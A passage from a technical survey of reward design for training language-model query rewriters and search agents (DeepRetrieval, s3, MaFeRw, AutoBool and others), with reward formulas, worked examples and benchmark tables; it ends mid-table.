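With labelled documents, a developer can train the rewriter without the answering model. Coelho et al. do this for questions asked in a conversation. They found that a ranking score with a short cutoff is too sparse a reward, because most rewrites leave the labelled passage outside the cutoff and receive no reward. They therefore compute the reward from the top 100 results.

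*Think Then Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same weakness in law and medicine, where a layperson's question may share hardly any words with the right document. In one case, a person married for nine years on a fake certificate asked about the legal liabilities. The relevant text was an article of China's Criminal Law on forging official documents. The paper's rewriter, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before the query, produced a query about criminal liability for forging and selling "state organ documents", and the retriever found the article.

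The main part of the reward compares the right document with wrong ones:

$$r(q')=\log s(q',d^*)-\log\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(q',d_i^-)\right)$$

Here $s$ is the frozen retriever's relevance score, $d^*$ is the labelled document and the $d_i^-$ are $N$ others. Li and colleagues derive the formula from a lower bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the query reduces uncertainty about which document is right. Suppose a vague rewrite scores 0.8 with the right document and an average of 0.7 with the wrong ones. Its reward is log(0.8/0.7), or 0.13. A more specific rewrite that scores 0.6 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.69, even though its score with the right document is lower. During training, the share of wrong documents that resemble the right one rises from 30% to 70%, which makes the comparison harder.

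The full reward also includes one point for retrieving the labelled document and another for correct formatting. Training uses GRPO with groups of eight rewrites. One rewrite in each group comes from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that was given the target document, so that early groups don't consist entirely of bad queries.

On the legal test set, the right article came first for 21.4% of queries, compared with 7.5% for the original questions and 17.1% for the best prompting method, which used a much larger model. The result fell to 13.9% without the contrastive term, 14.1% without DeepSeek-R1's rewrites, and 16.9% when plain similarity replaced the contrast. A rewriter trained as in Rewrite-Retrieve-Read reached 9.3%, though its reward was designed around a reader and this test measures only retrieval.

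In medicine, the success rate rose from 18.0% to 21.4%, or about eight more successes among 222 queries. Li and colleagues think rewriting helps less here because medical paragraphs are less rigidly written than statutes. One medical rewrite names two diseases that appear in the target document but not in the user's question, so the model may have partly learned to guess the document's contents.

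### Rewards without labels

Most organisations have plenty of questions and no labelled documents. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *RaFe*, take the reward from a reranker, a model that reads a question and a document together and scores their relevance. Search systems often use one to reorder the retriever's results. If the rewrite $q'$ retrieves the set of documents $D'$, its score is the reranker's average over them:

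$$S(q,q')=\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{d\in D'}M_r(q,d)$$

The reranker $M_r$ scores each document against the original question $q$, so a rewrite that changes the subject earns less reward even if the search results match the rewrite. In one of the paper's examples, a rewriter trained only by imitation turned a question about an athlete into one about a competition, while the rewriter trained on reranker scores kept the question about the athlete.

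Mao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter with PPO and with two methods that learn from stored examples. They labelled a stored rewrite good if it scored above the average for the whole training set. They compared the reranker's scores with two alternative measures, which were whether an answering model answered correctly and how many of the top five results contained the answer string. The table gives the results for KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each rewrite. FreshQA contains questions whose answers may change over time.

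| Training signal | FreshQA (answer score, %) | Natural Questions (exact match, %) | Hours to label 30,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 61.9 | 51.4 | |
| Imitation only | 60.6 | 50.4 | |
| Answer string in the results | 60.5 | 49.8 | 0.01 |
| Reader's answer | 62.3 | 51.3 | 78 |
| Reranker's scores | 62.1 | 51.6 | 0.67 |

The reranker and the reader did about equally well. This suggests that, when the test measures answers, noise in a reader's reward does less harm than Hsu and colleagues' recall figures would imply. But the reader took more than a hundred times as long to produce the labels. Looking for the answer string took almost no time but taught the rewriter nothing useful.

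Even the best rewriters barely improved on the user's own question (top row). Rewriting helped more when the system added the results of two rewrites to those of the original question and the reranker chose the top five. This raised exact match on HotpotQA from 43.2% to 46.8%, a gain of 3.6 points, but the rewriter trained only by imitation had already gained 2.6. The reranker also limits how good the rewriter can become, as Mao and colleagues admit, because the rewriter can learn only the distinctions that the reranker makes.

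*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) also does without labels but still uses the answering model. The method retrieves ten documents for each candidate rewrite, passes them to the answering model, and calculates their usefulness from the model's output, using a measure based on entropy, or uncertainty. These scores replace gold passages in training a conversational rewriter. Such a measure avoids penalising a good answer for its wording, though a query could presumably still score highly when the answering model is confidently wrong.

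### Mixing several rewards

Conversation makes rewriting harder because people leave things out. In an example from *MaFeRw* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a user asks about the most common elements in the earth's crust, learns that aluminium is third, and then asks "What's the atomic number?" Two rewriters filled in silicon, which had come up earlier, instead of aluminium. One of them had been trained with a reward based on a reader model's answers, as in Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. Wang and colleagues argue that such a reward is too sparse to guide a rewriter and makes training unstable.

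Their own rewriter, a small T5 model, adds up four scores:

- the similarity between the rewrite and the gold document
- the similarity between the retrieved documents and the gold answer, with more weight on higher ranks
- the word overlap between the reader's answer and the gold answer
- the word overlap between the rewrite and one written by a person

Training had taken several days because every step ran the search engine and a 13-billion-parameter reader. The researchers therefore trained three small reward models to predict the first three scores from the conversation and the rewrite alone. Given two rewrites, these models picked the better one 73 to 89% of the time. A learned reward removes some of the randomness in the reader's results, because it predicts the usual outcome for similar rewrites, but it also adds its own errors.

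MaFeRw's combined reward worked best. On QReCC, a dataset of conversations with human rewrites, the answers' word overlap with the gold answers was 37.1 with MaFeRw, 35.7 with a rewriter trained only by imitation and 35.5 with one trained on the reader's answers. On TopiOCQA, where conversations change topic, the scores were 24.0, 21.5 and 22.9 in the same order, so training on the reader's answers did improve on imitation there.

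Most of the improvement on QReCC came from rewarding resemblance to the human rewrite. This made up 60% of the reward, while the two document scores together made up 5%. A rewriter trained on resemblance alone scored 36.9, almost as high as one trained on the full reward. Wang and colleagues also found that training on the retrieved documents' similarity to the gold answer slightly improved QReCC's rankings but not the answers. The most dependable part of the reward therefore required people to write good queries, which makes the method less useful to anyone who doesn't have them.

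*Gen-Searcher* (2026) addresses a similar problem outside question answering. It trains an agent to find facts and reference pictures for a frozen image generator. A reward based only on the finished image was noisy and unstable, because the image also depends on the generator's ability and on chance, so *Gen-Searcher* replaced it with a dual reward.

### Paying only for the gain over plain retrieval

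Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, kept the reader's answer as the reward but changed which questions count and how the program marks them. Their system trains a 7-billion-parameter searcher that may search several times. After each search it selects up to three useful documents, and at the end it passes them all to a frozen reader. The reward, called Gain Beyond RAG (RAG, retrieval-augmented generation, is the usual name for answering with retrieved text), is

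$$\text{GBR}=\text{Acc}(\text{searcher's documents})-\text{Acc}(\text{plain retrieval})$$

where each term is 1 if the reader answers correctly with those documents and 0 if it does not. Plain retrieval means the top three results for the user's own question. The researchers computed the second term in advance and trained only on questions where it was zero, which cut the pool from 169,615 questions to 70,286. In practice, then, nothing is ever subtracted, and the reward is the reader's accuracy on questions that plain retrieval had failed.

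This filter removes most of the questions that the reader could answer from memory, and so most of the reward for useless searches. Such a question can still get through if the plain search results led the reader to a wrong answer. Any other documents might then let it answer correctly, and a useless search would be rewarded. The filter doesn't help when a search finds good documents but the reader still answers incorrectly, and Jiang, Xu and colleagues accept that their method relies on a capable reader.

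Training took 20 steps and used about 2,400 examples, compared with about 170,000 for Search-R1. On the same hardware, training took 114 minutes, compared with 3,780 for Search-R1. The figure of 2,400 excludes the earlier sorting of questions, which required running the reader on all 169,615 of them.

The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering datasets with three frozen readers. The Search-R1 row is based on the documents that Search-R1 retrieved, not on its own answers.

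| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 31.3 | 34.5 | 38.9 |
| Plain retrieval | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Search-R1's documents | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3's documents | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

s3's searcher had trained only with the 14-billion-parameter reader, yet it gained 7 to 8 points over plain retrieval with all three readers, so it had not simply adapted to that one. It also did well on five medical datasets without training on any of them. With medical texts added to the collection, Claude 3 Haiku scored 76.6% using s3's documents, 74.6% using plain retrieval and 71.8% using Search-R1's documents. On general questions, s3 led Search-R1 by only 1 to 2 points, and Search-R1 did better on MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. The searcher could also pass up to nine documents to the reader, while the plain retrieval used in the reward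 supplied three, so part of its reward may have come from giving the reader more text.

The scoring method mattered more than any of this. A frozen answering model tends to reply in full sentences, which exact match counts as wrong even when they contain the correct answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues therefore accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or if a language model judged it correct. This test agreed with human judgement on 96.4% of a sample, compared with 15.8% for exact match. A searcher trained with exact match as its reward averaged 50.5% on the general datasets, slightly below plain retrieval.

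Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QAgent*, ran into the same difficulty and relaxed exact match when they had a frozen reader answer the questions instead of the agent. They switched because, late in training, the agent had been earning more reward by making better use of what it found than by finding more. The new reward adds half a point if the gold answer appears anywhere in the rollout. With a 3-billion-parameter reader, the agent's documents gave an average exact match of 29.2% over five datasets, compared with 23.9% for plain retrieval and 24.6% for Search-R1's documents.

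*RAG-FGO* (2026) searches for better prompts and output settings without changing the rewriter's weights. Its feedback is still noisy, so it keeps a pool of strategies that have scored well across many rounds, which reduces the effect of any one lucky or unlucky result.

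## Retrieval scores as the reward

A program can score a list of search results as soon as the search engine returns it, by comparing it with the documents that annotators marked as relevant. Nobody has to write reference queries. Training is also faster because no reader model has to answer the question, and the reader's mistakes and stored knowledge don't affect the reward.

The method depends on the labels, so a relevant document that the annotators overlooked counts as irrelevant. In *Rethinking On-policy Optimization for Query Augmentation*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) group this training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's mathematics or code against a known result. They write that such checks avoid reward hacking. With a fixed check, there is no learned judge to fool, but a query can still score well by exploiting gaps in the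 labels or in the ranking measure.

### DeepRetrieval and its reward tiers

DeepRetrieval, built by Jiang and colleagues, is the best-known example. Its policy is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, which writes out some reasoning and then a query in a form that suits the search system. Keyword engines get words joined by AND and OR, dense retrievers get an expanded version of the user's sentence, and databases get SQL. PPO trains the policy, with a second copy of the same model as the critic, and two GPUs are enough for the 3-billion-parameter runs.

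The reward is the sum of two parts:

$$r(q,q')=r_{\text{retrieval}}(q,q')+r_{\text{format}}(q')$$

The format part of the reward is for following the required output structure. The retrieval part depends on the task. For literature search, Jiang and colleagues convert recall among the top 3,000 results into a few fixed reward levels. For question answering, they do the same with the rank of the first passage that contains the answer string.

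| Retrieval reward | Literature search: recall | Question answering: rank of first hit |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.7 or more | 1 to 5 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 6 to 20 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 to 0.5 | |
| 2.0 | | 21 to 50 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 51 to 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,001 to 3,000 |
| −3.5 | below 0.05 | below 3,000, or no hit |

The reward rises with recall in steps, so a recall of 0.49 earns 3.0, while recalls of 0.50 and 0.69 both earn 4.0. One of the paper's example topics, a drug meant to reduce blood transfusions during surgery, has 27 relevant studies. A query that finds 13 of them earns 3.0, and one more study adds a full point. A query that finds 19 earns 5.0, and finding the remaining eight adds nothing to the reward, though someone compiling a systematic review would want them. The largest step is from one study to two, which raises the reward from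 −3.5 to 0.1. This pushes an untrained policy to find something on every topic before it works on finding more.

At higher recall, the tiers can favour an uneven policy over a steady one. A policy with recall of 0.35 on every topic gets an average reward of 1.0. A policy with recall of 0.6 on half the topics and 0.1 on the other half has the same mean recall but gets an average reward of 2.25.

The cap at 0.7 may matter less in practice than in theory. The recall a query will reach on a new topic is hard to predict, so a policy is more likely to clear the threshold if it writes queries with expected recall well above 0.7. Something similar seems to have happened in question answering, where the reward is the same for any of the first five ranks. With BM25, the model's queries ranked a passage containing the answer first for 35.5% of Natural Questions, compared with 21.9% for the users' own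 wording, although part of that gain came from queries in which the model had included a guessed answer.

For the standard retrieval benchmarks, the reward is plain NDCG, with no tiers. Jiang and colleagues test with NDCG@10, which counts only the top ten results, but train with a cutoff of 3,000 so that fewer queries score zero. With one relevant document, the reward is 0.10 if the query ranks it 1,000th, 0.15 if 100th, 0.29 if tenth and 1 if first. Every improvement in rank therefore raises the reward, most of all near the top.

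### Results on standard benchmarks

The table gives NDCG@10 scores out of 100. The "prompted" columns show the best result among five untrained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with or without written reasoning.

| Dataset | BM25, original query | BM25, best prompted | BM25, DeepRetrieval | Dense, original query | Dense, best prompted | Dense, DeepRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
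| FEVER | 44.2 | 59.9 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 84.1 |
| NFCorpus (medicine) | 14.7 | 32.1 | 34.0 | 37.0 | 36.4 | 37.7 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 58.1 | 63.1 | 70.0 | 71.8 | 70.1 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 57.3 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 64.5 | 68.2 | 66.4 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | 44.8 | 47.8 | 53.1 | 70.4 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| MS MARCO, science questions | 38.8 | 35.4 | 41.1 | 31.1 | 33.5 | 36.1 |

On FEVER, training raised the BM25 score by 22.2 points and the dense retriever's score by 1.6. The dense retriever had already been trained on data from FEVER, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which left little to improve. For the MS MARCO science questions, the researchers used a different dense retriever, Contriever, which had not been trained on MS MARCO data. Rewriting raised its score by 5 points on the science questions but by only 0.1 on health questions.

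A good dense retriever can also help more than a trained rewriter. On FEVER, dense retrieval with the original claims scored 82.5, compared with 66.4 for BM25 with DeepRetrieval's rewrites. However, BM25 is much faster. For 13,332 queries over 5.42 million documents, writing the queries and searching took 352 seconds with BM25 and 12,232 seconds with dense retrieval.

Two of the paper's examples suggest what the policy learned. For the FEVER claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed", the relevant page is about Dennis, a motor racing businessman. GPT-4o's query contained his name once and added nine expressions for being out of work, and BM25 returned pages about unemployment. DeepRetrieval's query was clumsy but contained his name four times, and his page came first. Buck and colleagues' agent had also learned to repeat important words. The other example used a dense retriever and a HotpotQA question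 about which of two people is older. DeepRetrieval returned the question unchanged and kept its score of 0.88, while GPT-4o's rewrite scored zero. The prompt for dense retrieval allows the model to leave a query alone, and the model may have learned during training when to do so.

DeepRetrieval fails most clearly on SciFact, where prompted models beat it with both retrievers. With BM25, even the untrained Qwen model without reasoning scored slightly higher (65.1). Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the small training set, which has about 800 claims compared with about 110,000 for FEVER. The MS MARCO result also calls for some caution because it is based on 43 test queries.

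Some of the BM25 baselines are suspiciously low. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) lists published BM25 scores of 32.5 on NFCorpus and 66.5 on SciFact, and *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) reports 34.3 and 69.1. Compared with these scores, DeepRetrieval's 34.0 on NFCorpus is hardly an improvement, and its 64.6 on SciFact is worse than BM25 without query rewriting. Differences in the test questions are unlikely to explain the NFCorpus gap, because the two papers' scores for the same dense retriever almost agree (37.0 and 36.8). The HotpotQA baseline is close to the published 60.3, so the gain there looks sound, but it is only 2 points.

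### Stronger models without training

The models DeepRetrieval outperformed date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Xu and colleagues reran its method under controlled conditions and compared it with a simple alternative that needs no training. In the alternative, a prompted model writes a pseudo-document, an invented passage that might answer the question, and the retriever uses it as the query. This often matched or beat the trained rewriter, especially when a powerful model wrote the passage. Reinforcement learning improved results fairly consistently when the retriever was BM25, but with dense retrievers the gains were smaller and sometimes negative.

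The comparison takes into account that reinforcement learning uses computing in advance to specialise a small model, while prompting runs a larger model at every search. The small model might still be the better choice for a service that handles millions of searches. Xu and colleagues got their best results by combining the two methods, training the policy to write a pseudo-document and rewarding it with the retrieval score. Their conclusion is therefore more an argument against training a model to write short rewrites than against using retrieval scores as a reward.

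Other recent comparisons are more favourable to training. In one test in *It Takes Two to Match* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter version of DeepRetrieval scored 40.4 on NDCG@10, compared with 32.8 for BM25. An embedding model of similar size, with no rewriter, scored 41.9. *RICE-PO* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter query writer that averaged 65.7 on five benchmarks, while the best of several rerankers, a 13-billion-parameter model, averaged 56.3. Neither result shows how a small trained writer would compare with the strongest prompted models of late 2026.

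### Database queries

The same method can train a model to write SQL. The program runs each query on the database and gives a reward of 1 if the query returns the same data as the reference query. On BIRD, the harder of the two datasets Jiang and colleagues used, training began badly, so they added a reward of 0.3 for any query that ran without an error.

The paper's main text says that the 3-billion-parameter model outperforms GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on BIRD, but the results table contradicts this. The best version trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 49.0%, while GPT-4o scored 55.9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50.7%. An appendix states that the model remained below GPT-4o on BIRD. It did beat GPT-4o on the other dataset, Spider, by 74.9% to 73.4%.

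Matching data is a stricter test than an answer-span hit, but an incorrect query can still pass it. One BIRD question asks for the link to a particular user's rating of a film and specifies that the rating received 20 likes. If that user had rated the film only once, a query that ignored the likes would return the same link and receive full reward.

### Learning from rewards or from reference queries

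Jiang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits search better than imitation, because even an expert's reference query may not be the best one for a given engine. A model trained on retrieval scores can try wordings that no expert would think of and keep those that work. They cite as evidence the SQL results and DeepRetrieval's large lead on PubMed over a model trained on reference queries.

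SQL is the more controlled comparison, because both methods started from the same models. The imitation-trained models learned from the reference SQL and from reasoning that GPT-4o wrote. A "cold start" is one pass of imitation training before reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of queries that returned the right data. The models wrote out their reasoning in every case.

| Training | General model, BIRD | General model, Spider | Coding model, BIRD | Coding model, Spider |
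|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 55.1 | 33.6 | 54.5 |
| Imitation | 37.3 | 60.9 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 68.8 | 49.0 | 74.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 44.0 | 70.3 | 50.5 | 74.3 |

Reinforcement learning beat imitation of the reference queries in all four columns, by about 8 points on Spider and 3 to 4 on BIRD. Starting with imitation improved the result further in every column except the coding model on Spider, which did slightly worse. The gain was largest for the general model on BIRD, the harder dataset, presumably because a model that seldom writes a correct query has few rewards to learn from.

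Tu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, ran the same four-way comparison for text search. Like Nogueira and Cho's network, their rewriter reads the user's query and the top ten passages from a first search, but it writes free text. For the imitation stage, the untrained model wrote ten rewrites of each query, and a program kept the one that most improved NDCG@10. They used the 30,000 queries with the largest gains as training examples, then applied reinforcement learning, computing each reward with either BM25 or the dense retriever E5. The table gives NDCG@10 for a rewriter based on Llama 3.2 3B.

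| Training | MS MARCO, BM25 | MS MARCO, E5 | MS MARCO, BGE | TREC 2019, BGE | TREC 2020, BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 75.1 | 72.9 |
| Imitation | 25.1 | 36.8 | 38.4 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Both | 32.1 | 42.8 | 42.6 | 75.6 | 73.8 |

With the retrievers used in training, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The rewriter was not trained with BGE. When tested with BGE on the two smaller TREC test sets, it did slightly worse after reinforcement learning alone than with no training, but not after imitation. The differences are about a point and may be due to chance, but they would also fit a policy that had adapted to wording that worked well with its training retrievers.

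Imitation has a different meaning in this experiment because the model copied its own best rewrites, which the retrieval score had selected. Both stages therefore learned from retrieval outcomes. The experiment compares two ways of using the same score, so it provides little evidence about how good human reference queries are.

### Other ways to score the list

For its reinforcement learning stage, Generalized Pseudo-Relevance Feedback adds two measures together:

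$$r=\text{NDCG@10}+\lambda\,\text{Recall@100}$$

Suppose a question has one relevant passage. A rewrite that ranks it from 11th to 100th earns $\lambda$, and one that ranks it tenth earns $\lambda+0.29$. The first term rewards a query for moving the passage to the top, and the second rewards getting it into the top hundred. DeepRetrieval's long cutoff serves a similar purpose, but it also rewards progress between ranks 11 and 100, where this reward is constant.

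The full system raised the average score over six datasets outside its training data from 37.9 to 44.2 with BM25, from 45.8 to 48.3 with E5, and from 50.1 to 50.9 with BGE. The best prompted method with BM25 averaged 39.6, but it used the same 3-billion-parameter model, so this comparison does not address the objection about stronger models.

An example from the paper raises doubts about what a model learns from such a reward. A user asked for a definition of dignity for kids, and the first search missed the labelled passage, a dictionary entry. The untrained rewriter shifted to types of respect, which one of the retrieved passages discussed. The trained rewriter wrote out the definition itself, almost word for word from the missing entry. This does show resistance to misleading search results, as Tu and colleagues say, but the model seems to have recited the target document from memory.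 The entry's formal wording also may not be what a child needs.

Recall is also impractical outside benchmarks, because its denominator is the total number of relevant items, which nobody knows. *SeedER* (Shirzad, Wenkel and colleagues, 2026) tried a substitute reward. Its system selects up to 20 entries from a knowledge graph, a network of facts about, for example, drugs, genes and diseases, rather than writing queries. The reward is the number of correct selections divided by 20, so a person or a model has to judge only the selected entries.

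For any one question, the two rewards rank the possible selections identically, because each divides the number of correct entries by a constant. But training with the substitute gives more weight to questions with many answers than training with recall does. Finding one right answer adds 0.5 to recall if the question has two and 0.025 if it has forty, but it adds 0.05 to the substitute in both cases. GRPO would remove this difference because its updates don't depend on the scale of the rewards, but SeedER only subtracts the average reward, so the difference remains.

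Averaged over five training runs, the substitute gave recall among the 20 selections within 0.58 percentage points of the result with true recall on all three datasets, though individual runs varied more. Subtracting the average mattered far more. On the biomedical dataset, recall fell from 79.4% to 60.5% when Shirzad and colleagues left it out. The fixed denominator should also suit query writers when someone can judge the returned documents but not the whole collection, though it cannot show whether a search has found everything.

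### Training the retriever as well

All these methods treat the retriever as fixed. A team that controls its own retriever can train it and the query writer in turn, so that each adapts to the other. *Reinforced IR* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this without labels. A language model reads documents from the new collection and invents a question for each, and that document becomes the question's target $d^*$.

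In the first half of a round, the writer produces several pseudo-documents $h$ for each question. The system mixes the embedding of each with the question's embedding and measures the match with the target:

$$s(q,h)=\left(0.8\,v_q+0.2\,v_h\right)\cdot v_{d^*}$$

The highest- and lowest-scoring pseudo-documents form a preference pair for training if the best one scores higher than the plain question and exceeds the worst by a set factor. In the second half, the writer stays fixed while the retriever learns to place each question's embedding close to those of its target and the pseudo-documents. The retriever also learns from the writer's ranking of real documents by relevance. Training runs for three rounds, each on a different third of the questions.

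The question's term in the score is the same for every pseudo-document, so of any two, the one more similar to the target scores higher. The writer therefore learns to guess the target document's content. The score rewards this for an invented question, but a real user's question may have several good answers, and the score measures only similarity to the document from which the question came.

The combined training raised Contriever's average NDCG@10 over eight datasets from the BEIR benchmark from 35.4 to 52.3. Training only the retriever with the best existing method raised it to 45.3, and adding prompted pseudo-documents raised it to 46.4. Much of the 17-point gain was therefore available without training the writer, though the joint method added another 6 points. The average for BGE-M3, a stronger retriever, rose from 46.7 to 55.6. When Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the preference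 training with imitation of the best pseudo-document, the Contriever average fell by only 1.7 points. The developer must be able to change the retriever, so the method loses one of the main attractions of query rewriting.

*Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* keeps the retriever fixed and trains a 7-billion-parameter model to expand both the queries and the documents. On NFCorpus, this raised BM25's score from 34.3 to 40.3, while the same model before training reached 36.3. The gain with a dense retriever was again smaller, from 36.8 to 38.4.

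A poorly chosen reward for a query generator can also harm the retriever trained on its queries. *Lean Finder V2* (2026) trains a search engine for a library of computer-checked mathematics by alternating between training the retriever and training a generator that writes practice queries for it. Rewarding the generator only for queries that were difficult for the retriever left the retriever worse than before the round began, especially at the top ranks. Some of those queries were difficult because they did not match the mathematical statement they were meant to describe. After a reward for matching the statement was added, the retriever improved on every measure in the main test.

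## Finding every relevant study: systematic reviews and scholarly search

A systematic review collects every study on a particular question, such as whether a drug reduces bleeding during surgery, and draws one conclusion from them. Missing studies can change that conclusion, so reviewers want a search to retrieve at least 80 to 90% of the relevant papers. They then have to screen every paper it returns. A review can cost more than a quarter of a million dollars, and much of that goes to screening. Even when experts write the search, typically only 1 or 2% of the returned papers are relevant, so reviewers may screen 50 to 100 papers for every study they include.

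Reviewers also publish their searches so that others can check and repeat them. For this they rely on Boolean queries, which a paper either matches or doesn't. Jiang and colleagues give an example that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for a review of desmopressin, a drug also called DDAVP:

`(perioperative OR surgery) AND (desmopressin OR DDAVP) AND (blood transfusion)`

A paper must match at least one term in each of the three brackets. The query found 20 of the review's 27 studies. GPT-4o's query, which joined three terms with AND and included no synonyms, found four.

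Real review queries are usually much longer. They use tags that restrict a term to the title or abstract, and subject headings from MeSH, the fixed vocabulary that indexers use to label medical papers. *A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024) describes two ways to write these queries. In the conceptual method, a specialist identifies the main concepts and collects synonyms for each. In the objective method, the specialist starts with a small set of probably relevant studies and uses statistics to extract terms from them.

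### DeepRetrieval on PubMed and ClinicalTrials.gov

Jiang and colleagues trained DeepRetrieval to search PubMed, an index of medical papers, and ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of trials. They trained it on 12,801 questions for PubMed and 5,074 for the registry, and tested it on 4,217 and 1,692 respectively. Each question specifies the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. The relevant documents are the studies that a published systematic review cites.

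| Recall in the top 3,000 (%) | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Same model before training | 9.46 | 7.97 |
| Best prompted commercial model | 20.94 | 24.68 |
| LEADS | 24.68 | 32.11 |
| DeepRetrieval without reasoning | 51.90 | 53.31 |
| DeepRetrieval | 65.07 | 63.18 |

LEADS, a 7-billion-parameter model, learned by imitating reference queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. GPT-4o's own queries reached at most 19.72% on PubMed in the same test. The gap between LEADS and DeepRetrieval may therefore be due to poor reference queries as much as to any general weakness of imitation.

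DeepRetrieval may have learned from the labels that many medical reviews accept only randomised trials. Its query for the desmopressin review required the phrase "Randomized Controlled Trial", although the user's question had not mentioned randomised trials. It also required the term "DDAVP" and any one of four other terms. One of the four was "Desmopressin", which almost every paper on DDAVP mentions, so that last condition excluded very little. The query in effect searched for every randomised trial of the drug, whether or not it involved surgery.

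A recall of 65% is a large improvement but still well short of what a systematic review needs. The recall-based reward also ignores precision. A query that returns 3,000 papers gets the same reward as one that finds the same relevant studies among 100, even though reviewers would have to screen thirty times as many papers. Which papers fall within the 3,000 cutoff also depends on PubMed's ranking, whereas a reviewer screens the whole result set. These weaknesses matter less when a system needs only some good evidence. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025), which concerns the choice of medical scans, uses DeepRetrieval's PubMed model to fetch only 25 papers per condition.

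### AutoBool's reward for recall and precision

In *AutoBool*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026) trained a query rewriter specifically for systematic reviews, with a reward that includes precision. They started from 75,676 reviews in PubMed Central, an open archive of full papers. Each review's title served as the topic, and the papers cited in its results section as the relevant studies. After removing reviews without usable citations and 12 that overlapped with older test sets, they had 65,588 left.

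They trained on the older half, up to October 2021, and kept the newer half for testing. Running so many queries on PubMed would take too long, so the main results come from 1,000 reviews published after 1 November 2024. The researchers chose that date to fall after the training cutoff of Qwen3, their starting model. They found no official cutoff, so they relied on the model's own answers, which are weak evidence. Even if the cutoff is right, a new review mostly cites older studies, and many of those may be in Qwen3's training data.

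The policy has 4 billion parameters and learns by GRPO from groups of four queries, each run on PubMed. The reward is the sum of three parts. Two of them are format and validity, each of which adds or subtracts 10 points. A valid query has correct syntax and returns at least one paper but fewer than 200,000. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) adds a similar check to earlier prompting experiments so that malformed queries don't distort the evaluation results.

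The third part is −20 if the query returns nothing and −5 if it returns only irrelevant papers. Otherwise it is

$$F(r,p)=M\cdot r+M\cdot r^{\alpha}\cdot\log_{1+s}(1+s\cdot p)$$

where $r$ is recall, $p$ is precision and $M$ is a scaling factor, which the researchers set to 10. The constant $s$, set to 100, makes the logarithm rise steeply at first. The first percentage point of precision adds 0.15 to it, while going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.004. The factor $r^\alpha$ shrinks the second term when recall is low, so that a query earns little for precision until it finds a fair share of the studies.

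With $\alpha=1$, a query with recall of 0.70 and precision of 0.03 earns $0.70M+0.70\times0.30M=0.91M$. A query with recall of 0.35 and precision of 0.04 earns $0.35M+0.35\times0.35M=0.47M$. The first query is close to the model's average result after training, and the second is close to its average before training, with the best prompt in each case.

The formula also penalizes extra screening only lightly. Suppose a topic has 30 relevant studies. A query that returns 700 papers, including 21 of the relevant ones, gets a reward of $0.91M$. A query that returns 5,400 papers, including 27 of the relevant ones, gets $0.98M$, so the policy should learn to prefer it. Many reviewers would make the same choice, though not all would have the resources to screen that many papers.

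A simpler candidate for the reward was F3, a standard score that combines precision with recall and gives recall more weight:

$$F_3=\frac{10\,p\,r}{9p+r}$$

At the low precision typical of these searches, F3 weights precision too heavily. A query with recall of 0.70 and precision of 0.03 scores 0.22, while one with recall of 0.35 and precision of 0.10 scores 0.28. AutoBool's formula ranks the first query higher. When Wang, Scells and colleagues trained with F3, average recall was 37% instead of 70%, and the share of topics with recall above 80% fell from 47% to 12%.

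### Comparison with prompted models and experts

The table shows AutoBool with $\alpha=1$ and no written reasoning, and each prompted model with the prompt that gave the highest recall. CLEF TAR (72 topics) and the Seed Collection (40 topics) are older test sets for which experts' queries are available.

| Test set | Query writer | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Papers returned | Topics with recall above 90% |
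|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent reviews | Untrained Qwen3 | 34.6 | 4.0 | 514 | 6.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 43.9 | 6.4 | 440 | 9.4% |
| | o3 | 68.7 | 6.1 | 552 | 31.8% |
| | AutoBool | 70.4 | 3.0 | 732 | 32.3% |
| CLEF TAR | o3 | 74.5 | 8.8 | 663 | 40.3% |
| | AutoBool | 83.9 | 5.0 | 818 | 51.4% |
| | Experts | 84.6 | 2.1 | 14,327 | 79.2% |
| Seed Collection | o3 | 70.3 | 1.7 | 733 | 25.0% |
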